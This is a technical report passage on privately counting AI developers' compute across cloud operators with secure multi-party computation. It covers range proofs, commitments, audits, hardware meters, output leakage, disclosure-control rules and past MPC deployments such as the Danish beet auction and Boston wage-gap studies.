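The weakest available defense rejects only impossible figures. It is still necessary because, in arithmetic that wraps around at 1,024, an entry of 924 would count as −100.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh solve this by having the operator split both its figure and a proof into shares. Suppose the permitted range is 0 to 63, which takes six binary digits, and the servers calculate modulo 1,031.

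1. A writes 42 as 101010 and shares each digit separately. The servers can put the figure back together from the shares of its digits without exchanging messages.
2. A digit *b* is valid only if *b* × (*b* − 1) = 0, which is true of 0 and 1 and nothing else. A draws one curve, *f*, whose heights at positions 1 to 6 are the six digits, and a second, *g*, whose heights there are the digits minus 1. Each also has a random height at position 0.
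3. A multiplies the two curves to get a third, *h*, and sends the servers shares of *h* and of the two random heights.
4. The servers check that *h* is 0 at positions 1 to 6. They then pick a random position and check, still working on shares, that the heights of *f* and *g* there multiply to the height of *h*.

If A used a 2 as a digit, the product at that position would be 2 × 1 = 2. To pass the first check, A would have to send a false *h* that is 0 there. A false *h* can match the true product at no more than 12 positions, so checking a random position exposes the fraud about 99% of the time. With a 64-bit prime, the fraud would succeed less than once in 10^18 attempts.

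In tests with five servers around the world, this checking made the system 5.7 times slower than collecting the data with no privacy, compared with 267 times slower for conventional zero-knowledge proofs. For a survey of 434 true-or-false questions, a participant needed 26 milliseconds to prepare its submission, and the servers needed less than 2 milliseconds to process it. Privacy requires only one honest server, but the check is reliable only if all of them are honest. Servers counting compute would therefore need to run the check inside a protocol that withstands malicious servers.

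Pairwise masking needs another kind of proof, because a single server receives the masked figures and has no shares to check. In *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023), each participant proves in zero knowledge that its hidden numbers lie within a limit. The participants must also jointly prove that their masks cancel, since a false mask would change the total just as a false figure would. With 100 participants and 10,000 numbers each, the proofs raised each participant's communication from 45 to 47 kilobytes.

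That version stops when it detects an invalid entry. A second version, which needs 365 kilobytes, identifies the participants responsible and removes their entries from the sum. Identifying them is useful for compute reporting, but removing their entries is not, because the count must include every operator's figure.

A's false 30 passes all of these checks, because 011110 is as valid as 101010. A regulator can restrict exaggeration by setting each operator's upper limit according to the number of chips it owns, but the lower limit has to be 0, because many operators really have supplied nothing. Size limits are more useful when many phones train a model together. Bell and colleagues cite several studies in which such limits weakened attacks, since an attacker who wants to override hundreds of honest participants often has to send unusually large numbers. Among four operators, a change of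 9 units is enough.

Checking the sum does not expose false reports either. In Rajabi and Toorani's system, the notary broadcasts a combined tag that lets the hospitals check whether the server added their submissions correctly. But each hospital calculates its own tag from whatever it submits, whether true or false. Rajabi and Toorani do not claim protection against dishonest hospitals.

### Commitments and random audits

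An official who could see the figures might notice that A's had fallen from 42 to 30 while the developer was announcing a larger contract with A. In a private count, the official sees only "below". Hiding the inputs therefore prevents one of an auditor's easiest checks, which is to look at the numbers and ask about the odd ones.

Commitments restore part of this. Before the count, each operator publishes a hash of its figure combined with a long random number. Nobody can test guesses at the figure without the random number. The operator can later reveal both numbers to an auditor, and it can't substitute a different figure. The regulator also needs to know that the committed figure is the one in the count, or A could commit to 42 and enter 30. With Paillier encryption, the published ciphertext is both the commitment and the entry in the count. With secret shares, operators can use commitments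 that combine into a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers. A commits to each piece and to the whole figure, each computing party checks its own piece, and anyone can check that the commitments to the pieces combine into the commitment to the figure.

The computing parties can also look for odd figures without opening them. They can detect a fall of more than a quarter by checking whether four times an operator's new figure is less than three times its old one. A's figure fell from 42 to 30, and 4 × 30 = 120 is less than 3 × 42 = 126, so the auditor receives a warning. The parties do not have to keep old shares, because A can enter last quarter's figure again and they can check it against the old commitment. The test can flag an honest operator whose usage fell because a training run ended, and it can miss an operator that has understated its figures from the beginning, since those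 figures show no sudden drop. Each warning reveals something about one operator, so the auditor should receive it in confidence.

An auditor needs the records behind a figure to check it. Each operator could commit to a list of all its jobs, including the customer, chips and hours for each, and prove that the developer's jobs add up to the figure the operator entered. After the operators publish their commitments, a random draw that none of them controls selects the entries for the auditor to inspect. The operators reveal only those entries, and only to the auditor.

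Opening entries from the list can expose exaggerated or invented jobs, but not jobs that A left out. To find omissions, financial auditors start with outside evidence and check that it appears in the books. Here, an auditor could pick a random chip and a random week, find out who used the chip that week, and ask A to open the corresponding entry.

Suppose A owns 100,000 H100s. The 12 units it hid would have occupied about 960 of them for a year, or roughly 1% of A's total chip time. A hundred random draws from that total would have a 63% chance of finding at least one missing entry, and 300 draws would have a 95% chance. The earlier example required a detection probability above one in six, which takes 19 draws. But these odds assume the auditor can establish who really used each chip. If the only evidence is a log that A keeps, A can label the developer's jobs as its own research in both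 the log and the list.

### Checking against the developer's records

The developer can enter its own record of purchases from each operator as shares, and the computing parties can compare these with the operators' figures. They might reveal only whether each pair agrees to within 5%. If operator A enters 30 and the developer enters 42, the regulator learns that the two disagree, but not by how much. Estonian researchers tested a similar comparison on invoices for value-added tax.

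This comparison protects a developer against exaggerated usage reports, because the developer's own records contradict the false figure. It can also expose gaps in the scheme. If a developer declares purchases from an operator unknown to the regulator, the regulator can add that operator to the list.

The comparison fails when both sides want a low figure. A and the developer can agree to report 30, and a developer that structures its purchases to avoid the compute threshold has a reason to do so. The regulator then needs a record that would be costly for the two companies to falsify. Tax accounts are one possibility, because the developer will want to deduct the full $60 million it paid A. Money is only a rough measure of compute, though, since large customers negotiate discounts and some invoices combine chips with storage and other services. A precise comparison would require invoices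 that state the chip type and hours.

Customers can hardly falsify an operator's billing records, but the operator can alter them to deceive the regulator, so only copies held by someone else count as independent evidence. An operator's internal compute use produces no invoices, so the regulator has to check those figures against physical evidence.

### Chips and electricity

An operator's chips limit how much compute it could have supplied. If A has to account for all of its chips, its entries for customers, internal use and idle time must add up to its fleet's total capacity. The computing parties can check this sum without seeing the individual entries. To hide 12 units, A would have to report them under another entry. If it assigned them to another customer, that customer's declaration could contradict the entry, so A would do better to report them as internal use or idle time.

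Electricity records can help check reports of idle time. Heim and colleagues note that chips draw considerably more power when working, and that calibrating power readings for a particular device may improve estimates of the work done. A server that A lists as idle but that draws full power all week would be easy to notice. Readings for a whole site are much less useful. Including servers and cooling, 960 busy H100s draw very roughly 1.3 megawatts, out of about 140 for A's 100,000 chips, and ordinary variation could hide a difference of 1%. Power readings also can't distinguish the developer's job from A's own research.

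Chip sales and grid connections are more useful for finding operators outside the scheme, since even a company that reports nothing must buy chips and electricity. Executive Order 14110 would have required owners of very large AI clusters to report the clusters' locations. But according to Heim and colleagues, its threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. That is far above the 1,200 that D needs. A newer source might be the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the electricity grid. In August 2026 it published a revised approach with separate registrations for owners and operators of large computing loads, and raised the thresholds for both, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). Such a register would help to find large data centers, but probably not small operators that rent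 part of a building. For small operators, chip manufacturers' sales records are a better starting point, though chips can change hands after the first sale.

### Signed meter readings

The strongest defense is to prevent operators from choosing the figures they report. A protected meter in each server could count the operations or chip-hours and sign the result with a secret key that the operator cannot read. The meter could also split its reading into shares, sign each share, and encrypt it for one of the computing parties. The operator would forward these messages but could not change them, and each computing party would check the signature on its own share. Operator A could not turn 42 into 30 without suppressing some of the messages, and missing readings would be visible because every registered chip would have to report, even when idle.

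Some of the technology exists in Nvidia's H100 and many data-center processors, which contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area where software can run and produce signed evidence about itself. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer could use this to prove facts about its work without disclosing code or data. As of 2024, however, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and proving how much compute a training run consumed was one of the less explored applications.

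Even a perfect meter measures only the chip it is attached to and can't detect an unregistered chip elsewhere, so the regulator would still need an inventory of chips. Operators also hold the hardware for years and could try to extract the signing keys, so inspectors would have to check some machines for tampering.

A meter also cannot identify the customer. If A labels the developer's servers as internal research, every reading is correct but the developer's total is 12 units too low. The developer's software could prevent this by signing each job with a registered identifier, which the meter would include in its reading. But a developer cooperating with A could use a shell company's identifier instead, and the regulator would again have to establish who controls the customer.

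## What the answer gives away when few operators contribute

Even when every operator enters a true figure and every computing party is honest, the answer can reveal information about an individual operator. This output leakage does not depend on the cryptography. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) notes that it also arises when a trusted third party collects the inputs or secure hardware does the calculation. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, observe that the standard security models do not cover it, although companies increasingly use secure computation protocols in commercial products.

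### Subtracting the known figures

With two contributors, an exact total reveals each one's figure to the other. If only A and B supplied the developer and the regulator published a total of 73, A could subtract its own 42 to get B's 31, and B could find A's 42 in the same way. With four contributors, B, C and D would have to pool their figures to find A's 42. If the regulator published only whether the total exceeded a threshold, those three could work out only an upper or lower limit on A's figure.

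| Who is subtracting | Own units | Learns from "108" | Learns from "above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | The others supplied 66 | The others supplied at least 58 |
| B | 31 | The others supplied 77 | The others supplied at least 69 |
| D | 15 | The others supplied 93 | The others supplied at least 85 |
| B, C and D together | 66 | A supplied 42 | A supplied at least 34 |

The value of such a limit depends on what the observer already believed. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) treats each hidden input as a random variable whose probabilities everyone knows, and measures how far the output changes them. A surprising answer can reveal much more than an expected one. Suppose B knows that C and D supplied 35 units between them, and thinks A equally likely to have supplied any whole number of units from 30 to 61. The exact total would reduce these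 32 possibilities to one. The answer "above" rules out only 30 to 33 and leaves 28 possibilities, while "below" would have left four.

### How few suppliers a developer has

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. But output leakage depends mainly on how many operators supply a single developer, and even fewer do. The table gives estimates of each developer's computing capacity, in Nvidia H100 equivalents, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

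| Developer | Estimated capacity, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

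If OpenAI bought only from its three main suppliers, any two of them could calculate the third's figure from an exact total. For Google DeepMind, the total would be more or less Google's own figure.

Anthropic has added suppliers in 2026, and its preparations for a stock-market listing have made many of the contracts public. Its amended filing of 2 November lists minimum payments of $44.9 billion to Microsoft, $110 billion to Amazon and $121.3 billion to Google over roughly seven to ten years (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It has also agreed to deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In the same November filing, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply and compete with it, may "gain insight" into its compute needs.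 Developers therefore have their own reason to worry about a published total, since each supplier could subtract its own sales and see how much business went elsewhere.

### What outsiders can already estimate

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch builds its estimates from public information. OpenAI disclosed that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts of computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch divided this among the types of chip that Nvidia had been selling, using each type's power consumption, and got 1.74 million H100s. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud compute gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

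The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may be biased, so Epoch allows for a larger error. Epoch can also estimate how much one supplier, Amazon, provides, because Amazon built a large campus in Indiana for Anthropic and probably uses another in Mississippi for the same purpose. The two campuses together suggest that Amazon was supplying the equivalent of 500,000 to 700,000 H100s.

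An exact total would make this partial knowledge much more useful. An outsider who subtracts Amazon's share from Anthropic's estimated capacity now gets a range of about 140,000 to 1.2 million H100s for the remaining suppliers. If a regulator published a total of 1,190,000, that range would shrink to between 490,000 and 690,000. Most of that would be Google's, so publishing the total would reveal roughly how much Google supplies, even if no operator leaked its figure.

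A yes or no about these developers would reveal almost nothing. At 40% utilization, a fleet of 1,190,000 H100s performs 10^26 operations in about two and a half days, so anyone can guess that a developer of this size has crossed the Californian compute threshold. The answer would reveal more about smaller developers whose usage is close to the threshold. Outsiders know much less about what the chips are used for. Epoch's figures combine research, training and running finished models, whereas a count limited to training could show when a developer was preparing a new model.

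### What repeated counts add

A regulator would count every quarter, so people could compare successive results. Suppose D becomes a supplier in the second quarter and the published total rises from 93 to 108. If the other operators' figures have not changed, D supplied 15 units. If their combined usage may have moved by up to two units in either direction, D supplied between 13 and 17. With yes-or-no answers, a change from "below" to "above" would show only that D supplied at least one unit, if the others' figures stayed the same.

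Observers often know when a supplier joins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports, citing SpaceX's stock-market filing, that capacity for Anthropic was to increase during May and June 2026 and that either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Published totals for the quarters before and after the increase would have given observers a fair idea of how much compute SpaceX was supplying.

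When each count covers a long period, successive counts overlap, which gives observers more equations about the same figures. With an 18-month window and quarterly counts, each quarter's usage enters six successive totals. Baccarini and colleagues examined how a group can repeat a calculation on partly the same inputs, because protection that is adequate for one average may not be enough for a series of them.

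Even a fixed threshold reveals more than usual when a developer crosses it. If a training run adds six units a month and the monthly answer first becomes "above" in June, June's total must be between 100 and 105. With a quarterly count, it could be from 100 to 117.

A threshold that the regulator can move is much worse, because the regulator can then find the exact total by halving the range with each question. Ten questions are always enough for a total between 0 and 1,023, because 2^10 is 1,024.

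| Question | Is the total at least | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | No | 0–511 |
| 2 | 256 | No | 0–255 |
| 3 | 128 | No | 0–127 |
| 4 | 64 | Yes | 64–127 |
| 5 | 96 | Yes | 96–127 |
| 6 | 112 | No | 96–111 |
| 7 | 104 | Yes | 104–111 |
| 8 | 108 | Yes | 108–111 |
| 9 | 110 | No | 108–109 |
| 10 | 109 | No | 108 |

If the regulator can also choose which operators to include, it can ask ten more questions with D left out and learn that the others total 93. Subtracting 93 from the full total of 108 gives D's usage, 15. The protocol has then disclosed one operator's exact figure, even though it reveals only yes-or-no answers.

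An operator that receives the answers can do something similar by changing its own entry when the same usage is counted repeatedly. If A lowers its entry from 42 one unit at a time, the answer changes to "below" when A enters 33. A then knows that the other operators' total is 66.

### How statistical agencies decide what to publish

Statistical agencies have the same problem when they publish the turnover of an industry with only a few firms in a region. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025) warns that a firm that realizes a rival can infer its figure may refuse to answer the next survey, or answer falsely if the survey is compulsory. Output leakage could likewise encourage operators to underreport.

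The handbook's chapter *Magnitude tabular data* defines three common rules for deciding when a total is unsafe to publish:

- Under the minimum-contributor rule (the handbook's "minimum frequency rule"), a total is unsafe if it has fewer than a set number of contributors, usually three.
- Under the (*n*, *k*) dominance rule, it is unsafe if the *n* largest contributors together account for more than *k* percent of it.
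- Under the p-percent rule, it is unsafe if the amount left after removing the two largest contributions is less than *p* percent of the largest.

If *X* is the total and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two largest contributions, the p-percent rule forbids publication when

*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

The rule assumes that the second-largest contributor will estimate the largest contribution by subtracting its own from the total. This estimate is too high by the combined contributions of the other operators. In the running example, B calculates 108 − 31 = 77, which is 83% above A's 42. If the operators had instead contributed 80, 20, 5 and 3 units, also totaling 108, the second-largest operator would calculate 88, only 10% above the true 80.

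| Rule | 42, 31, 20, 15 | 80, 20, 5, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | Four: safe | Four: safe |
| Largest at most 90% of the total | 39%: safe | 74%: safe |
| Two largest at most 87% of the total | 68%: safe | 93%: unsafe |
| Remainder at least 15% of the largest | 35 of 42, or 83%: safe | 8 of 80, or 10%: unsafe |

A dominance rule based only on the largest contributor's share does not detect the disclosure risk in the last column. A rule based on the combined share of the two largest does, but it can also block harmless totals. For example, contributions of 50, 45, 8 and 5 fail the 87% test, although the second-largest operator would estimate the largest contribution at 63, which is 26% too high. The handbook therefore recommends the p-percent rule instead.

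These rules normally assume that contributors do not pool their figures. Protecting against three contributors who do requires at least five contributors in total, so the running example has too few. The handbook doubts that higher minimums are generally useful, because an agency rarely knows how many contributors might pool their figures. It gives the example of a group of 100 firms in which 99 have to publish their figures, so anyone can calculate the hundredth from the total. AI compute could come close to this case if operators and developers keep disclosing their largest contracts.

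The handbook also advises agencies to keep the parameters of dominance and p-percent rules secret. In the running example, B knows from the total that A supplied at most 77 units. If B also knew that the total had passed a 15% test and that A was the largest supplier, it could lower that limit to 66, because C and D together would have to supply at least 15% as much as A. Secret parameters are awkward in a system that operators and developers may want to challenge in court.

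American competition law used to have a comparable rule. In a policy statement on health care, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said they would not normally challenge surveys of prices and wages if a third party managed the survey and the data were more than three months old. Each published statistic also had to draw on at least five providers, none with a weighted share above 25%, and had to be aggregated enough to hide individual prices or pay. The agencies later applied this "safety zone" beyond health care, according to WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023). The running example would have failed two of these conditions, because it has only four contributors and A's share is 39%.

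The Justice Department withdrew the statement in February 2023, calling it "overly permissive" on subjects including information sharing. The FTC also withdrew its version (DLA Piper, 2026). McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges* recounts the reasons Doha Mekki, a senior department official, gave at the time. One was that five participants may not be enough if together they hold a large share of the market, which describes AI compute well. She also warned that new algorithms had made older data more valuable to competitors. Both agencies began seeking comments on new guidance for competitors in 2026 and, according to Pillsbury, extended the deadline to 21 May. Operators therefore cannot assume that five contributors make a published total lawful.

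### Limiting what the answer reveals

The most effective precaution is to send the answer only to the regulator, since rival operators have the most to gain from subtraction and know the most about what to subtract. This does not protect operators from the regulator, which may already have invoices from some of them. Operators may also infer the answer from what the regulator does next. If it opens a public investigation soon after a count, they will suspect that the answer was "above".

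A fixed threshold prevents the search by halving, provided that the list of operators is fixed too. If the regulator needs more flexibility, a query budget can limit how many questions it asks about the same developer and period. Three freely chosen thresholds would narrow 1,024 possible totals to 128. But a regulator that already knew the total was between 90 and 121 could find it exactly with five, so even a small budget doesn't guarantee that the total stays secret. The budget also has to cover subsidiaries, or the regulator could ask about the same group once with a subsidiary and once without it.

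A reasonable limit for enforcement would be one threshold question per developer per quarter, over a fixed list of operators. The regulator would then need another source of data to study market shares or trends.

The protocol could also refuse to answer when too few operators contribute or one of them dominates. The computing parties can test both conditions on the hidden figures with a few extra comparisons. They would have to count only entries above zero, since ten operators may take part when only two supply the developer. But a refusal also reveals information. If the minimum is three and the protocol refuses because too few operators contribute, the regulator learns that the developer has at most two suppliers, and a supplier that hears of the refusal learns that it has at most one rival for this customer.

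Refusing to answer also protects developers that are above the threshold, such as one that bought 60 units from A and 48 from B. Replying "below" in such cases would hide the refusal but would be false. It would be better to give the regulator the yes-or-no answer regardless of how many operators contribute, and to apply the statistical rules only to totals that it wants to publish.

Adding random noise to the total works well when there are many small contributors. Under the usual standard, differential privacy, changing any one participant's figure can alter the probability of each possible result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, which is about 2.7 when the parameter ε is 1. One common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the largest change one participant could make to the total, divided by ε.

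To hide whether A supplied 42 units or none, with ε set to 1, the scale has to be 42. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 59 units, more than half of the total of 108. The regulator would get the wrong answer whenever the noise lowered the total by more than 8, and the probability of that is

½ × *e*^(−8/42) ≈ 41%

This is only slightly better than tossing a coin. If 1,000 operators had each supplied 20 units, the same noise would be about 0.3% of the 20,000-unit total.

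Reducing the chance of a wrong answer to 5% would require a noise scale of about 3.5. That would hide changes of three or four units in an operator's figure, but not the presence of a supplier as large as A. The regulator could also average out the noise by repeating the count. Averaging 100 counts of the same figures, each with fresh noise, would reduce a standard deviation of 59 to about 6, so a system that relied on noise would still need a query budget.

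## Past deployments with confidential business figures

Organizations have used MPC on real business figures since at least 2008. None of the deployments below involved computing power, but several faced problems that operators and a regulator would also face, such as deciding who runs the servers and finding mistakes in figures that nobody can see.

### Danish farmers and Estonian IT companies

In January 2008, 1,229 Danish farmers took part in an auction of contracts to grow sugar beet. The European Union had cut its support for the crop, so production needed to move to the farms where it paid best. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, explains why the farmers didn't give their bids to a single party. Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed sugar beet, negotiated prices with the same farmers and could have learned from the bids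 how productive each farm was. But Danisco also administered the contracts, so the auction couldn't go ahead without it. Hiring a consultancy as a neutral auctioneer would have been expensive.

Danisco, the growers' association and a research project each ran one of three servers. Farmers entered how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, and software in their browsers split these numbers into secret shares. The servers compared the hidden totals of supply and demand at one price, then halved the range of prices and repeated the comparison. About 12 comparisons were enough to find the price at which supply matched demand. About 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. The researchers did not time the auction because they did not want to compute anything they hadn't told the farmers about. In test runs with random bids on three laptops, the computation for 3,000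 bidders took less than an hour and a half.

The system assumed semi-honest servers and had no protection against cheating bidders. Bidders had an interest in a working auction and little reason to attack it. According to Bogetoft and colleagues, none of the three organizations seriously suspected the others of planning an attack, but none wanted to be responsible for storing the bids. About 80% of the farmers who answered a survey said it was important that their bids stayed confidential. Danisco had the most to gain from reading the bids, but it could run a server because it could not read them without a second organization's help.

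The Estonian IT industry association, ITL, began using MPC in early 2011 to collect its members' revenue, exports and other financial figures. The government published similar statistics only once a year, more than six months late. ITL's board consists of the heads of competing companies, so members might have been reluctant to send it their figures. *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis* (Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson) describes a system with servers at three member companies. The servers sorted each type of figure separately, so the board received separate ranked lists of revenues and profits, both without company names. With a small membership, a board member could probably still guess whose revenue was highest.

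About half of the 12 members who answered a survey said they had submitted their figures only because of the security measures. But a single administrator set up all three servers and ran the calculations, to save the host companies work. That person could have collected all the shares, which is the weakness of a common administrator described earlier. Bogdanov and colleagues write that each host should maintain its own server in future.

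### A tax board that chose an unencrypted system

Estonia's tax board considered using MPC on data from companies that had a strong reason to lie. In 2013 it estimated the state was losing more than €220 million a year in value-added tax, partly because companies left sales out of their declarations. A new law would have required companies to report their transactions with every partner they did more than €1,000 of business with in a month. The president blocked it, objecting to the cost for companies and to a database containing almost all of the country's business secrets.

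In *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection*, Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues describe a prototype meant to overcome the second objection. Companies would split their invoice data among servers run by the tax board, the Estonian Traders Association and a state agency that maintains registers. The servers would compare each company's declared sales with its customers' declared purchases and give the tax board only risk scores. The board could then request detailed records from companies with high scores. A private count of compute would work in much the same way. The inputs would stay hidden, only the authority would see the result, and an ordinary investigation would follow.

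The board accepted that MPC protected the data better than existing technology, but it had two concerns:

- **Secrecy of the risk rules.** The board's analysts kept their methods for spotting fraud to themselves. With MPC, the organizations running the other two servers would have had to know and approve them.
- **Speed.** The researchers estimated that the prototype would need ten days to process a month of data, about 50 million transactions from 80,000 companies. The board processed its existing tax returns in three days. The estimate was itself an extrapolation from generated data for up to 2,000 companies.

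Meanwhile the government revised the law to give companies more time to adapt, and the president let it pass. The board went ahead with an unencrypted system.

Neither concern would be a serious obstacle for compute reporting, because the threshold is public and the calculation takes seconds. But the Estonian case suggests that an authority has little reason to accept the inconvenience of MPC once it can legally collect the data in readable form.

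The tax board did later allow real tax records into an MPC system, for a study of whether students with jobs were less likely to graduate on time. A presentation on Sharemind, the MPC software used in all three Estonian projects, gives a timeline of the approvals. In January 2014, the data protection agency ruled that the country's data protection law did not apply to this processing. A year later, after an audit of the program code, the tax board agreed to upload the records. The organizations involved signed an agreement in February 2015.

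### Wage gaps in Boston

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor and local employers, has used MPC since 2015 to measure gender and racial pay gaps. Employers had promised to contribute payroll data but worried about legal and commercial risks. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) reports that outside organizations that might have held the data also feared being sued. Boston University then proposed MPC. The project took two years to reach its first use, and most of the effort went into explaining the method to employers and making it easy to use.

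*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes the design. An employer's browser adds a random mask to each pay total, then sends the university the masked total and an encrypted copy of the mask that only the council can decrypt. The university adds up the masked totals, and the council subtracts the masks. The university and the council would have to collude to read one employer's figures. The server does not release a result for fewer than five employers.

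About 40 employers took part in 2015 and about 70 in 2016. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* (Lapets, Jansen and colleagues) reports that by 2017 there were 114, with 166,705 employees, or roughly 16% of the area's workforce. In the 2017 data, white women earned 75 cents for every dollar earned by white men, and Hispanic women 49 cents. *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (Wojtanik, 2023) reports that the overall gap between women and men fell from 30 to 21 cents in 2023. But the council never sees individual figures, so if different employers take part each time, it can't easily tell how much of such a change is due to that.

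Some employers insisted that the university and the council sign non-disclosure agreements, even though the masked data they received was meaningless on its own. Lapets and colleagues suggest that a "non-collusion agreement" with enforceable penalties would protect employers better, because the danger was collusion.

The university also adapted the system for nine Boston companies that wanted to know how much they spent with minority-owned suppliers. This trial, in March 2018, had about as many participants as a count of compute would have. The software accepted numbers only up to 2^32 − 1, about 4.3 billion, and one company's figure was higher. The researchers converted everyone's shares to arithmetic that wraps at 2^40, without reconstructing the figures, and the count continued. The failure revealed that the company's figure was above the old limit, but anyone could have worked that out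 from its published earnings.

The company could report this problem because the software returned an error. Without a range check, an operator in the running example that entered 1,100 units would contribute only 76, and nobody would notice. Lapets and colleagues warn that participants' mistakes are often impossible to correct once they are part of a hidden total. The Boston software therefore warned employers about suspicious entries before submission and let them replace their figures until the session closed.

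### Compulsory reporting in Massachusetts

The closest recent example of a government using MPC on compulsory company reports is also in Massachusetts. A 2024 state law requires employers with more than 100 employees to report the sex, race and job category of their staff. Boston University researchers analyze the reports for the state.

Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage* describes how the technology worked in Boston, where employers masked their own figures. For the state's data, employers instead upload a copy of a form they already file with the federal government, according to the Massachusetts Municipal Association. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026) says the researchers received these forms as PDF files, some of them handwritten, and used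 text-recognition software to extract the numbers. They kept the files on computers that had never been connected to the internet, in a room with controlled access, and MPC protected the data only during the analysis that followed.

| Stage | Private and nonprofit employers | State and local government |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions received | 2,294 | 57 |
| Data successfully extracted | 1,962 | 34 |
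| Used in the report | 1,526 | 34 |
| Share of the relevant workforce covered | About 37% | About 57% |

The law therefore produced data on well under half of the private workforce. Some forms were illegible, in the wrong format, duplicated, or for workplaces outside the state. Boston University's *How BU’s Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable* reports the project's lead cryptographer's estimate that participation in the first round, in 2025, was similar, at 30 to 40%. A survey can still be useful with gaps like these, but one missing operator can change the result of a compute count, so a duty to report compute would need much stricter enforcement.

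Because the researchers could read the forms, they were able to compare entries with the row and column totals on each form and correct large discrepancies by hand. After these corrections, the data for private employers were an estimated 98% accurate. If employers had submitted secret shares, the researchers would have had to build such checks into the protocol. The researchers also added random noise to the published counts, usually changing each by no more than 45 people. Noise of that size hardly matters for a workforce of 760,000, but it would matter in a count with only a few operators.

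The forms from private employers contain no pay figures, so the state system has not yet been tried on their most sensitive data.

### Cyber losses and bank risk

Companies rarely disclose what cyberattacks have cost them, because this could damage their reputation. They could give the figures to a trusted third party, but Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* points out that someone might break into its systems. *SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) presents a platform from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that adds up such losses under homomorphic encryption with a split key.

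Seven companies, each worth or earning billions of dollars, supplied data for the first trial, according to Vumetric's *MIT scientists unveil cybersecurity aggregation platform to gauge effective measures* (2020). The researchers linked the companies' losses to a standard list of nearly 200 security measures to find which failures cost the most. MIT News reported that three types of failure had each cost the seven companies a combined total of more than $1 million.

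With only seven contributors, output leakage is as much a concern here as in compute reporting. *Advancing SCRAM* (Magrefty, 2024), a later MIT thesis, deals with privacy in datasets this small.

In 2012 Andrew Lo, who later helped design SCRAM, proposed with Emmanuel Abbe and Amir Khandani that banks use MPC to pool figures on their risks. Banks treat their positions as trade secrets, so regulators and the public may not see when many banks are exposed to the same danger. The protocols would calculate totals, correlations and measures of concentration without revealing any one bank's position. The proposal is the closest regulatory parallel to compute reporting, since in both cases a few large competitors each hold part of the information and the danger may be visible only in the total. But it was only a proposal, so it provides no evidence of how banks or regulators would behave.

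### How operators differ from earlier participants

Most contributors to these projects wanted the result. Farmers got a market for their contracts, and companies could compare themselves with others in their industry. An operator gets no similar benefit from a compute count and may lose a customer because of it.

| Project | Contributors | Participation | Reason to enter false figures |
|---|---|---|---|
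| Danish auction | 1,229 farmers | Voluntary | Weak; a false bid could lead to an unwanted trade |
| Estonian IT association | Member companies | Voluntary | Weak; the results named no company |
| Estonian tax prototype | 80,000 companies planned | Compulsory | Strong; hidden sales reduce tax |
| Boston wage gaps | About 40 to 114 employers | Voluntary | Weak; only totals were published |
| SCRAM | 7 companies | Voluntary | Weak; each wanted reliable results |
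| Massachusetts reports | 1,526 employers used | Compulsory | Weak; only totals were published |
| Compute reporting | About 10 operators | Compulsory | Strong if a large customer is near the threshold |

Only the Estonian tax prototype had contributors with as strong a reason to lie as operators have, and it never processed real declarations. It checked for false reports by comparing buyers' records with sellers'. A compute count could similarly compare operators' figures with the developer's.

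Errors also matter more when there are fewer contributors. One farmer's mistake would hardly move the price in an auction with more than a thousand bidders, but a single operator's error can change the result of a compute count.

The Danish, Estonian and Boston systems all used semi-honest protocols. This was reasonable where the organizations running the servers wanted the project to succeed and would have damaged their reputations by cheating. However, these projects do not show that the stronger protocols recommended for compute reporting work smoothly in regular use. Laboratory tests show that those protocols are fast enough, but not how well several organizations would handle a failed check or an accusation of cheating.

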